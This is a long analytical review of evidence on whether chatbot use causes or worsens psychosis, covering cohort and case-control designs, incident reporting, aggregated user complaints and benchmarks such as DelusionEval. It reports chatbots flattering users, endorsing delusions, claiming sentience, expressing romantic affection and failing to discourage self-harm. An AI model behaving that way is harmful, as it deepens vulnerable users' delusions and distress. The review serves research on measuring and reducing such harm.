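Researchers could look for an excess of psychosis among heavy chatbot users with a *cohort study*, which records how much people use chatbots while they are well and then counts how many light and heavy users fall ill. Psychosis is rare, so the groups have to be very large. If 50 in 100,000 light users fell ill each year and heavy use doubled that rate, a one-year study would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual false alarm rate of 5%. To detect a 20% increase, it would need about 860,000 in each group.

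A *case-control study* compares the earlier use of people who have just fallen ill with that of healthy people from the same population. If 10% of the healthy group were heavy users and heavy use doubled the odds of psychosis, about 18% of the patients would have been heavy users, and about 280 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

Psychiatrists know how to run such a study. *Childhood Adversities and Psychosis Across Populations* uses data from EU-GEI, whose researchers tried to find every adult under 65 who came to mental health services with a first psychotic disorder in 17 places across six countries, and invited them to join a case-control study. The data come from 2010 to 2015, so chatbots played no part, but researchers running a new study could ask participants about their chatbot use or, with permission, read their chat logs.

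The hard part is telling the effect of a chatbot from the habits of people who are already at risk. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025, using a questionnaire on early symptoms of psychosis. People with high scores were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI. Among those who had, however, 53 of the 241 high scorers used it several times a day, compared with 60 of the 604 low scorers. The *odds ratio*, which divides the odds of heavy use in one group by the odds in the other, is

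(53 / 188) / (60 / 544) = 2.56.

A single survey cannot show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. If the symptoms came first, a cohort study that did not account for them would find more illness among heavy users even if the chatbot caused none of it. In this survey, high scorers made up 47% of the heaviest users and 26% of the rest. Suppose that 1% of high scorers and 0.05% of low scorers fall ill each year, whatever they do online. The heaviest users would then fall ill about 1.7 times as often as the others. To avoid this error, a study would have to measure symptoms before the heavy use began.

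Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would be no more reliable. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) describes a study of 12 million people in Ontario, where the yearly rate of new psychotic disorders among people aged 14 to 20 rose by 60% between 1997 and 2023. Most of that period came before such chatbots existed.

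No published cohort or case-control study appears to compare psychosis in chatbot users with psychosis in similar non-users. The closest work from 2026 is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, in which Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for AI-related words. They found 73 people with a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI, and judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28 of them, or 0.013% of all the patients.

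Of those 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. The proportion was much lower among patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes (3 of 17) and among those who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use (8 of 28). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. But a doctor also has more reason to look for a trigger when an illness is new, and so to ask about chatbots and record the answer. The raters thought a chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

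The 0.013% figure shows how often doctors recorded the problem, which may be much less often than it occurred. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. Since Bergson and colleagues had no comparison group of people who didn't use chatbots, even a perfect count of their patients could not have shown that the problem was more common among chatbot users.

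### The reporting odds ratio

Drug regulators often have plenty of reports and poor figures for how many people take each drug. One way round this is to compare the mix of complaints about one product with the mix about all the others. Take an invented database of 10,000 complaints about chatbots:

| | Reports of delusions | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 | 940 |
| All other chatbots | 90 | 8,910 |

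The *reporting odds ratio* is

(60 / 940) / (90 / 8,910) = 6.3.

With counts of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5 to 8.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A regulator would probably want to look into Chatbot A. The regulator still would not know whether A's users were six times as likely to become deluded, because the ratio describes only complaints and nobody has counted the users.

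The ratio depends as much on the number of other complaints as on the number of reports of delusions. If A broke down for a day and 3,000 people complained, the ratio would fall from 6.3 to 1.5 even though nobody's mental health had improved.

Publicity can do the opposite. Suppose A were no worse than its rivals and had 10 reports of delusions among its 1,000 complaints, which gives a ratio of 1. A newspaper then runs a story about a man whom A supposedly drove mad. Readers who use A, or whose relatives do, become four times as likely to report delusions, and the ratio rises to 4. A story about chatbots in general would distort the ratio less, because reports of delusions would increase for every product and the increases would cancel. But newspapers usually name the product, and it is usually ChatGPT. ChatGPT accounts for 68% of the reports to the Human Line Project. The researchers think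 this may reflect its market share, but its fame may also have contributed.

Publicity also affects how databases describe incidents. The OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis and Mental Health Crisis* (2026) is an entry with an AI-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor. It combines several users' experiences into one incident and states that the chatbot's interactions "directly triggered these harms". News stories about a few patients cannot establish that. Anyone counting entries would count these people as one case, and a worried relative who reads the entry would take the cause as settled, perhaps before writing their own report.

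### From counts to trends

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to get something useful out of such records. They describe six filters that a harm must pass to reach a public database:

1. The harm occurs and somebody can detect it.
2. Somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. A record of it exists and survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
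5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definitions.

The case of the woman with the companion chatbot could be lost at any of these filters. She might blame herself for her low mood, or delete the app and lose the conversations, and a journalist is unlikely to write about her. A shocking answer from an American chatbot that spreads online will pass far more of the filters than slow, diffuse harm to people without money or good English.

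Because the losses multiply, only 1.6% of cases would reach the database if half passed each of the six filters. If press coverage then raised the chances of passing the second and fourth filters from 50% to 90%, the database would record more than three times as many cases, even if harm had not increased.

A count of incidents therefore combines people's readiness to report, the amount of use, and the harm done per use. Mengesha and colleagues first define what they want to count with a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. For the man with the physics theory, an analyst might ask: among adults who talk to a chatbot for more than two hours a day, how many have a first psychotic episode per year?

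The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as a register of car crashes. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources or, if that isn't possible, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains. Mengesha and colleagues count abstention as a finding. Abstention seems right for psychosis *caused* by chatbots, since present evidence is compatible with anything from no cases to hundreds of thousands a year.

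When there is enough evidence, the classification depends on the trends in use and in harm per use. If use is growing, the problem is "escalating" when harm per use is also growing and "mitigating" when it is steady or falling. If use is falling, the problem is "concentrating" when harm per use is growing and "receding" when it is falling. Trends can be accurate even when totals are not, because a source that misses 99% of cases in both years still gives the right ratio between the two years. This no longer holds if publicity changes the share of cases the source misses.

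#### The self-harm case

Mengesha and colleagues applied this to conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, involved an AI system encouraging such thoughts or behaviour, or failing to discourage them.

Raw counts were nearly useless. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which looked like an almost tenfold rise. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but a few of the twelve described whole populations, so the estimated number of harms in 2025 was between about 10,000 and 110,000.

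The researchers therefore made estimates from partial sources. They took OpenAI's published share of users who showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week and applied it to everyone in the United States who used such systems. They also used OpenAI's test results to estimate that about 60% of the replies were bad until July 2025, then 20%, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
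| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of 1.7, so the researchers classified the problem as mitigating, with medium confidence. When they allowed for errors in the estimates, they gave this classification a probability of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". They stress that total harm still rose.

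The result relies on OpenAI's own tests. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's rate of bad replies, so dividing harm by exposure only returns an average of OpenAI's rates. The improvement they found is the one OpenAI had already reported. Because OpenAI tested deliberately difficult conversations, the estimate of millions of bad responses is probably too high. The estimate also doesn't show how many people in these conversations went on to hurt themselves, or whether that number rose or fell.

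### Aggregated individual reporting

Better data would require a more organised way of collecting users' reports. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a standing system in which people report bad experiences with a specific AI product. An administrator combines the reports as they arrive and takes an agreed action if a pattern appears. The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. In their ChatGPT example, a report would contain the transcript and the user's notes, and a dangerous pattern would lead OpenAI to return to an earlier model.

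Something like this happened by accident in April 2025, when so many people posted examples of GPT-4o's flattery on Twitter that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. At about the same time, families on Reddit were describing relatives with "spiritual delusions", some of which had begun weeks before the update, but these reports drew no comparable response. Dai and colleagues think the delusions were probably harder to fix. They also speculate that likes and reposts on Twitter roughly added up the complaints, while the families' accounts on Reddit stayed separate. People could share the flattery as a joke, but few will repost a stranger's account of a relative in distress.

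Collected complaints can reveal patterns only if someone analyses them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned and requires an answer, but does not analyse the collection for patterns. VAERS, the American system for reports of side effects from vaccines, was designed to find such patterns.

#### How the test works

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, describe a way to test for a pattern. It asks whether one group of users files more than its share of the reports. Let μ₀ be the group's share of all users and μ its share of the reports. The administrator chooses a factor β, such as 2, and tests whether

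μ > β × μ₀.

The administrator repeats the test after every new report. With an ordinary test, this much repetition would almost guarantee an eventual false alarm. The method therefore uses a stricter threshold, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however many reports arrive. The threshold is stricter still when the administrator monitors many groups at once.

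Dai and colleagues tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, in 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β set to 2, versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, which would have been in February or March 2021. Researchers confirmed the pattern only later, in a retrospective analysis of the reports. Dai and colleagues knew in hindsight to look for myocarditis, whereas in real use somebody would first have to think of searching for it, but doctors had already published individual cases by then.

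A group can be over-represented in reports because its members are harmed more often or because they report harm more readily. If a group files β times its expected share of reports, and its ratio of reports to real harm is at most *b* times the average, then its risk is at least β / *b* times the average. For example, a group that files 1.75 times its expected share and over-reports by at most 25% has at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average risk. The administrator cannot determine *b* from the reports alone, and so has to assume a value or study it separately.

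If young men filed far more than their share of the unexplained reports linking chatbots to delusions, this might only show that young men develop psychosis more often. Comparing who files reports can identify who is suffering without showing that the chatbot caused it.

Grouping users by the version of the model they received would help with this, if the developer had assigned the versions at random. Suppose that a tenth of users get an update and that 30 of the next 100 reports of delusions come from them. Because of the random assignment, the two groups should have the same proportion of people who were about to fall ill and should have seen similar news coverage. The update is then the most likely explanation for the extra reports, unless users can tell which version they have and complain because of it. The split would have to last for weeks or months to detect a harm that develops as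 slowly as the one in the sister's letter.

#### What the developer has to supply

Every version of the test depends on μ₀, and only the developer knows how many people use each version of its chatbot, how heavily, and with which settings. The developer also knows when it updated the chatbot and can check a reported conversation against its logs. A developer that runs the reporting system itself therefore has the best information and can act on a pattern immediately.

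A developer that runs its own reporting system may define the system's scope too narrowly, ignore what it finds, or keep the findings to itself. An outside administrator has more freedom to publish and can put pressure on the developer through the press or the courts, but foundations often pay for such projects, and many close when the money ends. An outsider would also have to persuade the developer to disclose how many users had each version before it could run the test on the update. Either kind of administrator may receive large numbers of false complaints from organised campaigns, or hardly any complaints if people do not know where to send them.

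## Turning reported distress into a test

A pattern in users' reports can alert a developer to a problem but does not show whether the next model will cause it too. To find out before release, somebody has to turn the reports into a test by collecting transcripts, labelling what the chatbot did in them, giving a new model the chance to do the same, scoring its replies, and checking that the scores are valid.

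### From transcripts to labels

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some came through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, the support group behind the 185 reports. The logs contain 391,562 messages, most of them from conversations with GPT-4o. The man with the physics theory would have been a typical participant, since about half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light.

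The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. That makes sense in a study of delusions, but it would have excluded the woman with the companion chatbot.

After reading samples of the logs, the team drafted 53 labels and narrowed them to 28. Each label describes one behaviour in one message, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. There were too many messages to check by hand for every label, so a Gemini model rated how well each label fitted, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 7 or more as a match for most labels, but required 9 for those about self-harm and violence.

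By this count, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%.

The labels are only moderately reliable. In a sample of 560 decisions, Gemini agreed with the majority of the human raters 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more, with a kappa of 0.61. Two researchers read every message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 marked suicidal but only 82 of the 133 marked violent. Moore and colleagues recommend caution about any percentage that comes from automated labelling, including their own.

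More basically, the study has no logs from similar users who came to no harm. The chatbots restated what the user had said in 36.3% of their messages, but they may do that just as often for someone planning a holiday. Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, but a user already attached to a chatbot might both write such messages and keep talking. The labels describe what happened in harmful conversations but don't show which parts caused the harm.

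### Putting a new model into the conversation

The simplest way to test a new model is to send it scripted user messages. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 scripts of twelve messages each. The user begins lonely or curious, becomes deluded, and finally asks for help acting on the delusion. In half of the scripts, the user states the delusion and the harmful intention openly, and in the other half, the user disguises them as ordinary requests. The eight models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier, did worse on the disguised versions. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested that the user seek help.

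A script makes models easy to compare because they all receive the same messages, but no reply can change the user's mind. If a model gently challenges the man's physics in its fifth reply, he is just as convinced in his seventh message as if it had agreed with him.

Twelve messages are also far fewer than the reported cases involve. To test a longer history, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, had a researcher talk to GPT-5 Instant for 116 turns as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that he lives in a computer simulation. The team then gave five other models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, presenting the chatbot's replies as the model's own. Each model had to answer the same twelve messages from Lee, including one in which he proposes to stop taking his psychiatric medication. Four more messages made sense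 only after the full history.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 589 excerpts from real conversations, taken from the logs of 18 users. For each user message in an excerpt, the model being tested receives the conversation up to that point and writes a reply. Another model scores the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then discard that reply and continue with the original chatbot's reply, because the user's next message was a response to it. Most excerpts are about 20 messages long because the researchers could not reliably remove identifying details from longer ones.

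In other tests, a second model plays the user and responds to what the chatbot says. One of these is SIM-VAIL, from the Nature Medicine study *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. It combines five vulnerabilities, including psychosis and mania, with six intentions to make 30 user profiles, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, describes one intention as getting the chatbot to endorse a risky action.

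MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 809 measures of good or bad behaviour, covering much more than mental health. Each measure uses six conversations per model. The simulated user has a hidden aim and raises certain points at fixed moments but otherwise improvises. Across repeated conversations, these fixed points reduced disagreement from 18.9% to 6.1% on whether the user had covered the planned material.

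| Test | Who writes the user's messages | Length | Models tested | Who scores the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholls and colleagues | A researcher playing one fictional user | 0, 50 or 116 turns of history, then one message | 5, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 | Human coders |
| DelusionEval, by Moore and colleagues | 18 real users | About 20 messages, with hundreds more in a separate experiment | Models up to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 | GPT-5.1 |
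| SIM-VAIL, in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* | A model playing 30 user profiles | At most 10 turns | 9, in 810 conversations | An automated judge |
| ImpactBench, by MIT Media Lab | A model playing teenagers and adults | Several turns | 10, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.6, in 48,540 conversations | An automated judge |

With a simulated user, researchers can test whether a better reply changes what happens next. In SIM-VAIL, replacing a single worrying reply early in a conversation made the later exchanges safer. This can help a developer decide where to intervene, although the user who responded well to the better reply was a model, not a person with mania.

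### How recent models score

The figures below, from DelusionEval, are the percentages of replies that showed each kind of behaviour. Delusional behaviour includes endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, and relational behaviour includes expressing romantic affection. The figure for Grok's delusional behaviour is derived from the reduction the researchers report.

| Replies | Delusional | Relational | Facilitating harm |
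|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |

The original replies make a poor baseline because the researchers chose excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, yet it scored far better when the researchers retested it on the same excerpts. If a model gives a bad reply half the time and researchers keep only its bad replies, a second attempt will seem to halve the problem even though the model is the same. GPT-5.4 reduced delusional behaviour by about 35 percentage points compared with GPT-4o's second attempt, but the reduction would be about 71 points compared with the original replies.

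Selection may not explain the whole difference. Moore and colleagues suggest that the original ChatGPT may have behaved worse partly because of its system prompt or its memory of other conversations, neither of which their test includes. If so, the test will also make today's chatbots look safer than they are in use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares models reached through a programming interface with the ChatGPT app and website, which researchers almost never test even though people have these conversations there.

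Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed more delusional behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo, at about 50% compared with 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 showed more relational behaviour than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, at 27.0% compared with 13.6%. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence more often than the original chatbots, which did so in 25.0% of the relevant replies, but its rate was still only 63.2%.

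SIM-VAIL's results fit the broad trend. Its researchers found worrying behaviour in most of the chatbots, but significantly less in newer ones. The University of Oxford warns that the results don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke it. The same warning applies to DelusionEval, whose users were already in trouble.

Of the four tests, ImpactBench covers the most recent models. On average, they showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations but avoided the undesired behaviour in only 53.1%. In emotional conversations, they invited the user to keep talking in all but 1.7% of cases. Such an invitation is merely polite for most people, but it may be bad for someone who has been up until four in the morning with a chatbot. The transcript may not show the time or how long the user has been awake.

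### Does a longer history make a model worse?

In the study with Lee, GPT-4o's average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 instead challenged Lee's beliefs and expressed concern more as the history grew. Their average risk scores were 0.26 and 0.12.

In DelusionEval, however, even GPT-5.4 did worse with more conversation history. When the researchers added another 350 messages before the excerpts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

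The difference may come from how much evidence each model starts with. A model with no background on Lee starts with one strange message, which might come from a novelist or a joker, so the first 50 turns add much evidence that he is unwell. A model in DelusionEval usually has that evidence already. Another few hundred messages may add little more evidence, while making the conversation longer and giving the model more of the old chatbot's replies to imitate. Imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the effect remained after Moore and colleagues controlled for how often the old chatbot had behaved in the same way.

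The evidence for the reassuring result is also weaker. Nicholls and colleagues used one fictional user, Lee, and collected one reply per model for each combination of message and history. They repeated two of these combinations five times each and got mostly consistent answers. This gives some confidence in the replies, but it cannot show how the safer models would respond to someone less obviously ill than Lee.

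### Checking the scores

Researchers can check a score by asking experts whether they agree with it, or by finding out whether people who use higher-scoring models are harmed less.

Most of the evidence is that automated scores agree with human judgments. The University of Oxford reports substantial agreement between SIM-VAIL's automated scores and clinicians who judged the same conversations. In ImpactBench, the automated judge agreed with the majority of an outside panel in 83.3% of cases. But the panel members often disagreed with each other. Their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 depending on the behaviour, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.12, agreeing with the majority means little, because a slightly different panel could have had a different majority.

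The 77.9% accuracy figure given for DelusionEval's judge comes from the earlier study of the 19 logs, in which Gemini did the labelling. DelusionEval uses the same instructions with GPT-5.1, which may be more or less accurate. GPT-5.1 is also an OpenAI model scoring other OpenAI models, so the scoring is worth repeating with another company's model as the judge.

Nobody has checked any of the four tests against what happened to users. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that its scores do not directly measure effects on people, and calls linking the two an essential next step. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot, one of which scores better, and comparing the harm each group reports. Until someone does this, a good score means only that experts would probably approve of the replies.

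### Experiments on people

Experiments with human participants measure effects that researchers can only assume in these tests. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, either by typing or by speaking to one of two voices, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

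The assigned conditions made fairly little difference overall. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent at the end, and to see less of other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so this finding is only a correlation, and lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

These outcomes are close to what users report when they describe dependence. They are less relevant to the woman with the companion chatbot, whose trouble began when a chatbot she had known for a year changed. The trial was also far too small to study psychosis. Even at the upper estimate of 100 new cases per 100,000 people a year, 981 people would be expected to have

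981 × 0.001 × 28 / 365 = 0.075

cases in four weeks. If ChatGPT had doubled the risk, the expected number would still have been only 0.15.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of flattery more directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026). In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or did not. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Because the chatbots were assigned at random, the flattery is the likely cause of these differences.

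This supports one link in the feedback loop Dohnány and colleagues proposed, in which a chatbot's agreement makes the user more certain. The man with the physics theory may have experienced something similar, night after night. But overconfidence in a quarrel is very different from a delusion, and the experiment measured attitudes straight after a conversation. The "dependence" in the title refers to trust and willingness to return, which is milder than the dependence families describe.

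### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that would be 630,000 and 1.35 million people.

The percentages depend on OpenAI's definitions and on how well its methods detect what they are looking for. Let *p* be the share of users who really show the signs, *s* the fraction of those users whom the method detects, and *f* the fraction of all other users whom it flags by mistake. The share it flags is then

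*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose that 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the method detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everybody else. It will flag 0.07% of users, more than 40% of them by mistake. It will also flag 0.07% if 0.14% of users show these signs and it detects half of them with no false alarms. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare enough for small differences in measurement to change the figures considerably.

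OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users in a week, whereas the 0.076% rate of severe potential for distorting reality that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude is a share of conversations. Nicholls and colleagues describe the two rates as comparable, but comparing them requires knowing how much severe conversations cluster among the same people. If each conversation had an independent 0.076% chance of being severe, somebody who had 20 conversations a week would have a 1.5% chance of at least one severe conversation. In reality, severe conversations probably cluster among fewer people, which would make the share of users affected lower than this estimate.

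Even a perfect count would include people who would have been ill without ChatGPT. But OpenAI can use the estimate to judge roughly how many people will be affected if its chatbot answers them badly.

### What the tests leave out

The tests above all examine a chatbot's words, but many of the harms that reach incident databases arise elsewhere. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, analysed 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. For each one they chose the failure most directly involved:

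| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people and organisations deployed or governed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour or another technical fault | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

In one case, pupils in Spain used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls never used the app, so no test of how it treated its users would have protected them. Jiao and colleagues conclude that a model can pass every benchmark and still do severe harm in the wrong setting.

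That conclusion is plausible, but the study did not test it, because the researchers ran no benchmarks on the systems involved. The 15% also understates the share of incidents that a test of a model could find. The largest group includes 146 incidents of over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design, among them the death of a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to a Character.AI persona. DelusionEval already scores chatbots' text for claims to have feelings and expressions of love. Adding these incidents to the 196 would raise the share to 26%. The boundaries between categories are uncertain, and the researchers treat their findings about types of failure as provisional.

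The incidents are a filtered sample, since 1,143 of the 1,331 came from the OECD's monitor. Jiao and colleagues warn that slow harms such as dependence are under-reported, so a developer who used these incident counts to decide what to test would give those harms too little attention.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that some slow harms leave traces in the conversation as a whole, even though no single reply reveals them. One way to find these traces is to examine the user's messages. *AI Psychosis* (2026) trains a classifier on Reddit posts and uses it to score every turn of a conversation for language related to delusions, to see whether the score rises. So far researchers have tested only simulated conversations this way, and there a rising score shows only how one program responds to another. On the man's real logs, the scores might show roughly when his ideas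 changed.

Another way is to have a second model read the whole dialogue. *Lost in Delusion* includes a prompt for a model to decide whether the user seems deluded and then recommend how the chatbot should answer. A developer also needs to test the chatbot's own replies, because a model that can identify a delusion when asked may still go along with it in conversation.

Neither method would help the woman with the companion chatbot. Her messages contain no delusions, and the chatbot's replies after the update are brisk but faultless. DelusionEval counts expressions of affection as undesirable, so the update that distressed her would probably have improved the chatbot's score. A developer who relied on that score could distress more users in the same way while believing its product had become safer.

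Tests can score warmth separately from risk instead of treating it as a fault. Nicholls and colleagues did this and found that the safer models often drew on their established relationship with Lee to help him accept a correction. To test for harm like the woman's, a developer could have the new version of a warm chatbot continue a long conversation from the old one. A judge could then measure how much the tone had changed, but only people who had used the old version for months could show whether the change hurt them.

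## Arguments for and against discounting unexplained reports

A developer that asks long-time users whether an update hurt them must decide how much to believe their answers. One reason for doubt is coincidence, since many of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users will fall ill whatever it does. Other reasons concern users' expectations, the time it takes to read their reports, and the burden of proof. Each justifies some doubt, but usually about less than its defenders suppose.

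### Suggestion

People who expect a change tend to perceive one. Once the programmer has read forty posts about her coding assistant getting worse, she will notice mistakes she would have ignored in the spring. Someone who has heard that an update ruined people's companion chatbots may feel a loss even if her own hasn't changed. Doctors call harm that comes from expecting harm a *nocebo effect*, the counterpart of the placebo effect, in which expecting a benefit produces one. If most unexplained reports arise this way, an engineer who looks for a fault in the system usually won't find the cause there.

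Researchers have studied suggestion by telling people about AI systems that do not exist. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told some participants that an AI would choose word puzzles to suit them, for instance by watching them through a webcam. Everyone got puzzles of the same difficulty, with no help from an AI. Participants who believed the AI was real expected to do better, and in the second of two experiments they also thought afterwards that they had. Error rates did not differ significantly.

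In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) also tried suggesting harm. Their 64 participants had to recognise letters that appeared for a twentieth of a second, and in half of the trials an AI was supposedly adjusting the pace. One group read that the AI had improved earlier users' performance, while the other read that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and raised stress. Neither group had any AI, and the warning made no clear difference to what people expected. On average, participants put their score at 71% with the AI and 65% without it, but they got about 90% right in both conditions. In an online follow-up, 46 people had to answer questions about the warning correctly before they could continue. They still expected to work faster with the AI, although they no longer expected to get more answers right.

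So people can misjudge what an AI system does for them, but in these experiments they erred in its favour. If the programmer shares that bias, she is more likely to overlook a decline than to imagine one. The experiments are only weak evidence about her, because a session lasted about 70 minutes and only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed in the AI. Negative suggestion has also worked with other software. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment in which expecting delays in a video game made people play worse and enjoy it less. In a study that Kosch and colleagues cite, players judged a dull game more harshly when good ratings had led them to expect an enjoyable one. A new AI model might likewise attract complaints because its developer had promised so much, even if it is no worse than the old one.

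Suggestion can explain a harm only if the person expected it before it happened. The man with the physics theory expected a breakthrough, and his sister wrote to the company only once he was in hospital. News stories about chatbots may have shaped her explanation, but a fear of chatbots cannot have made him ill. Expectations also cannot change a coding tool's logs.

### Electromagnetic hypersensitivity

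Researchers have thoroughly tested one comparable complaint. Some people get headaches, skin irritation or trouble concentrating, and blame mobile phones, Wi-Fi routers or phone masts. The condition is often called electromagnetic hypersensitivity, but researchers prefer "idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields" because it leaves the cause open.

In a *provocation study*, researchers expose such people to a real field or a sham one. In a *double-blind* study, neither the participant nor the experimenter knows which. In *Idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields (formerly 'electromagnetic hypersensitivity')* (2010), Rubin and co-authors reviewed 46 blind or double-blind studies with 1,175 volunteers who had the condition. They found no robust evidence that the fields triggered symptoms, but did find support for a nocebo effect.

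*Symptom Presentation in Idiopathic Environmental Intolerance With Attribution to Electromagnetic Fields* (Eltiti, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) reanalyses two such studies by what participants believed. In one study, participants spent 50 minutes at a time with a phone-mast signal on or off, then said which they thought it had been. One comparison included 29 sufferers who had judged the signal to be on in one session and off in another, when exactly one of the two was a sham. Of these, 17 were right, and random guessing would do at least as well 23% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 10, the sufferers' discomfort averaged 2.7 when they believed the signal was on and 1.9 when they believed it was off.

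Eltiti and colleagues consider a nocebo effect a reasonable explanation for the symptoms. But at the end of each session, participants judged whether the signal had been on, so feeling bad may have led them to decide that it was. Healthy volunteers, who did not think such signals affected them, also reported more symptoms when they judged the signal to be on, which fits this interpretation. Experiments in which researchers announce a sham exposure beforehand avoid this problem. In one that Eltiti and colleagues cite, most volunteers who had been led to expect a headache from a device reported one.

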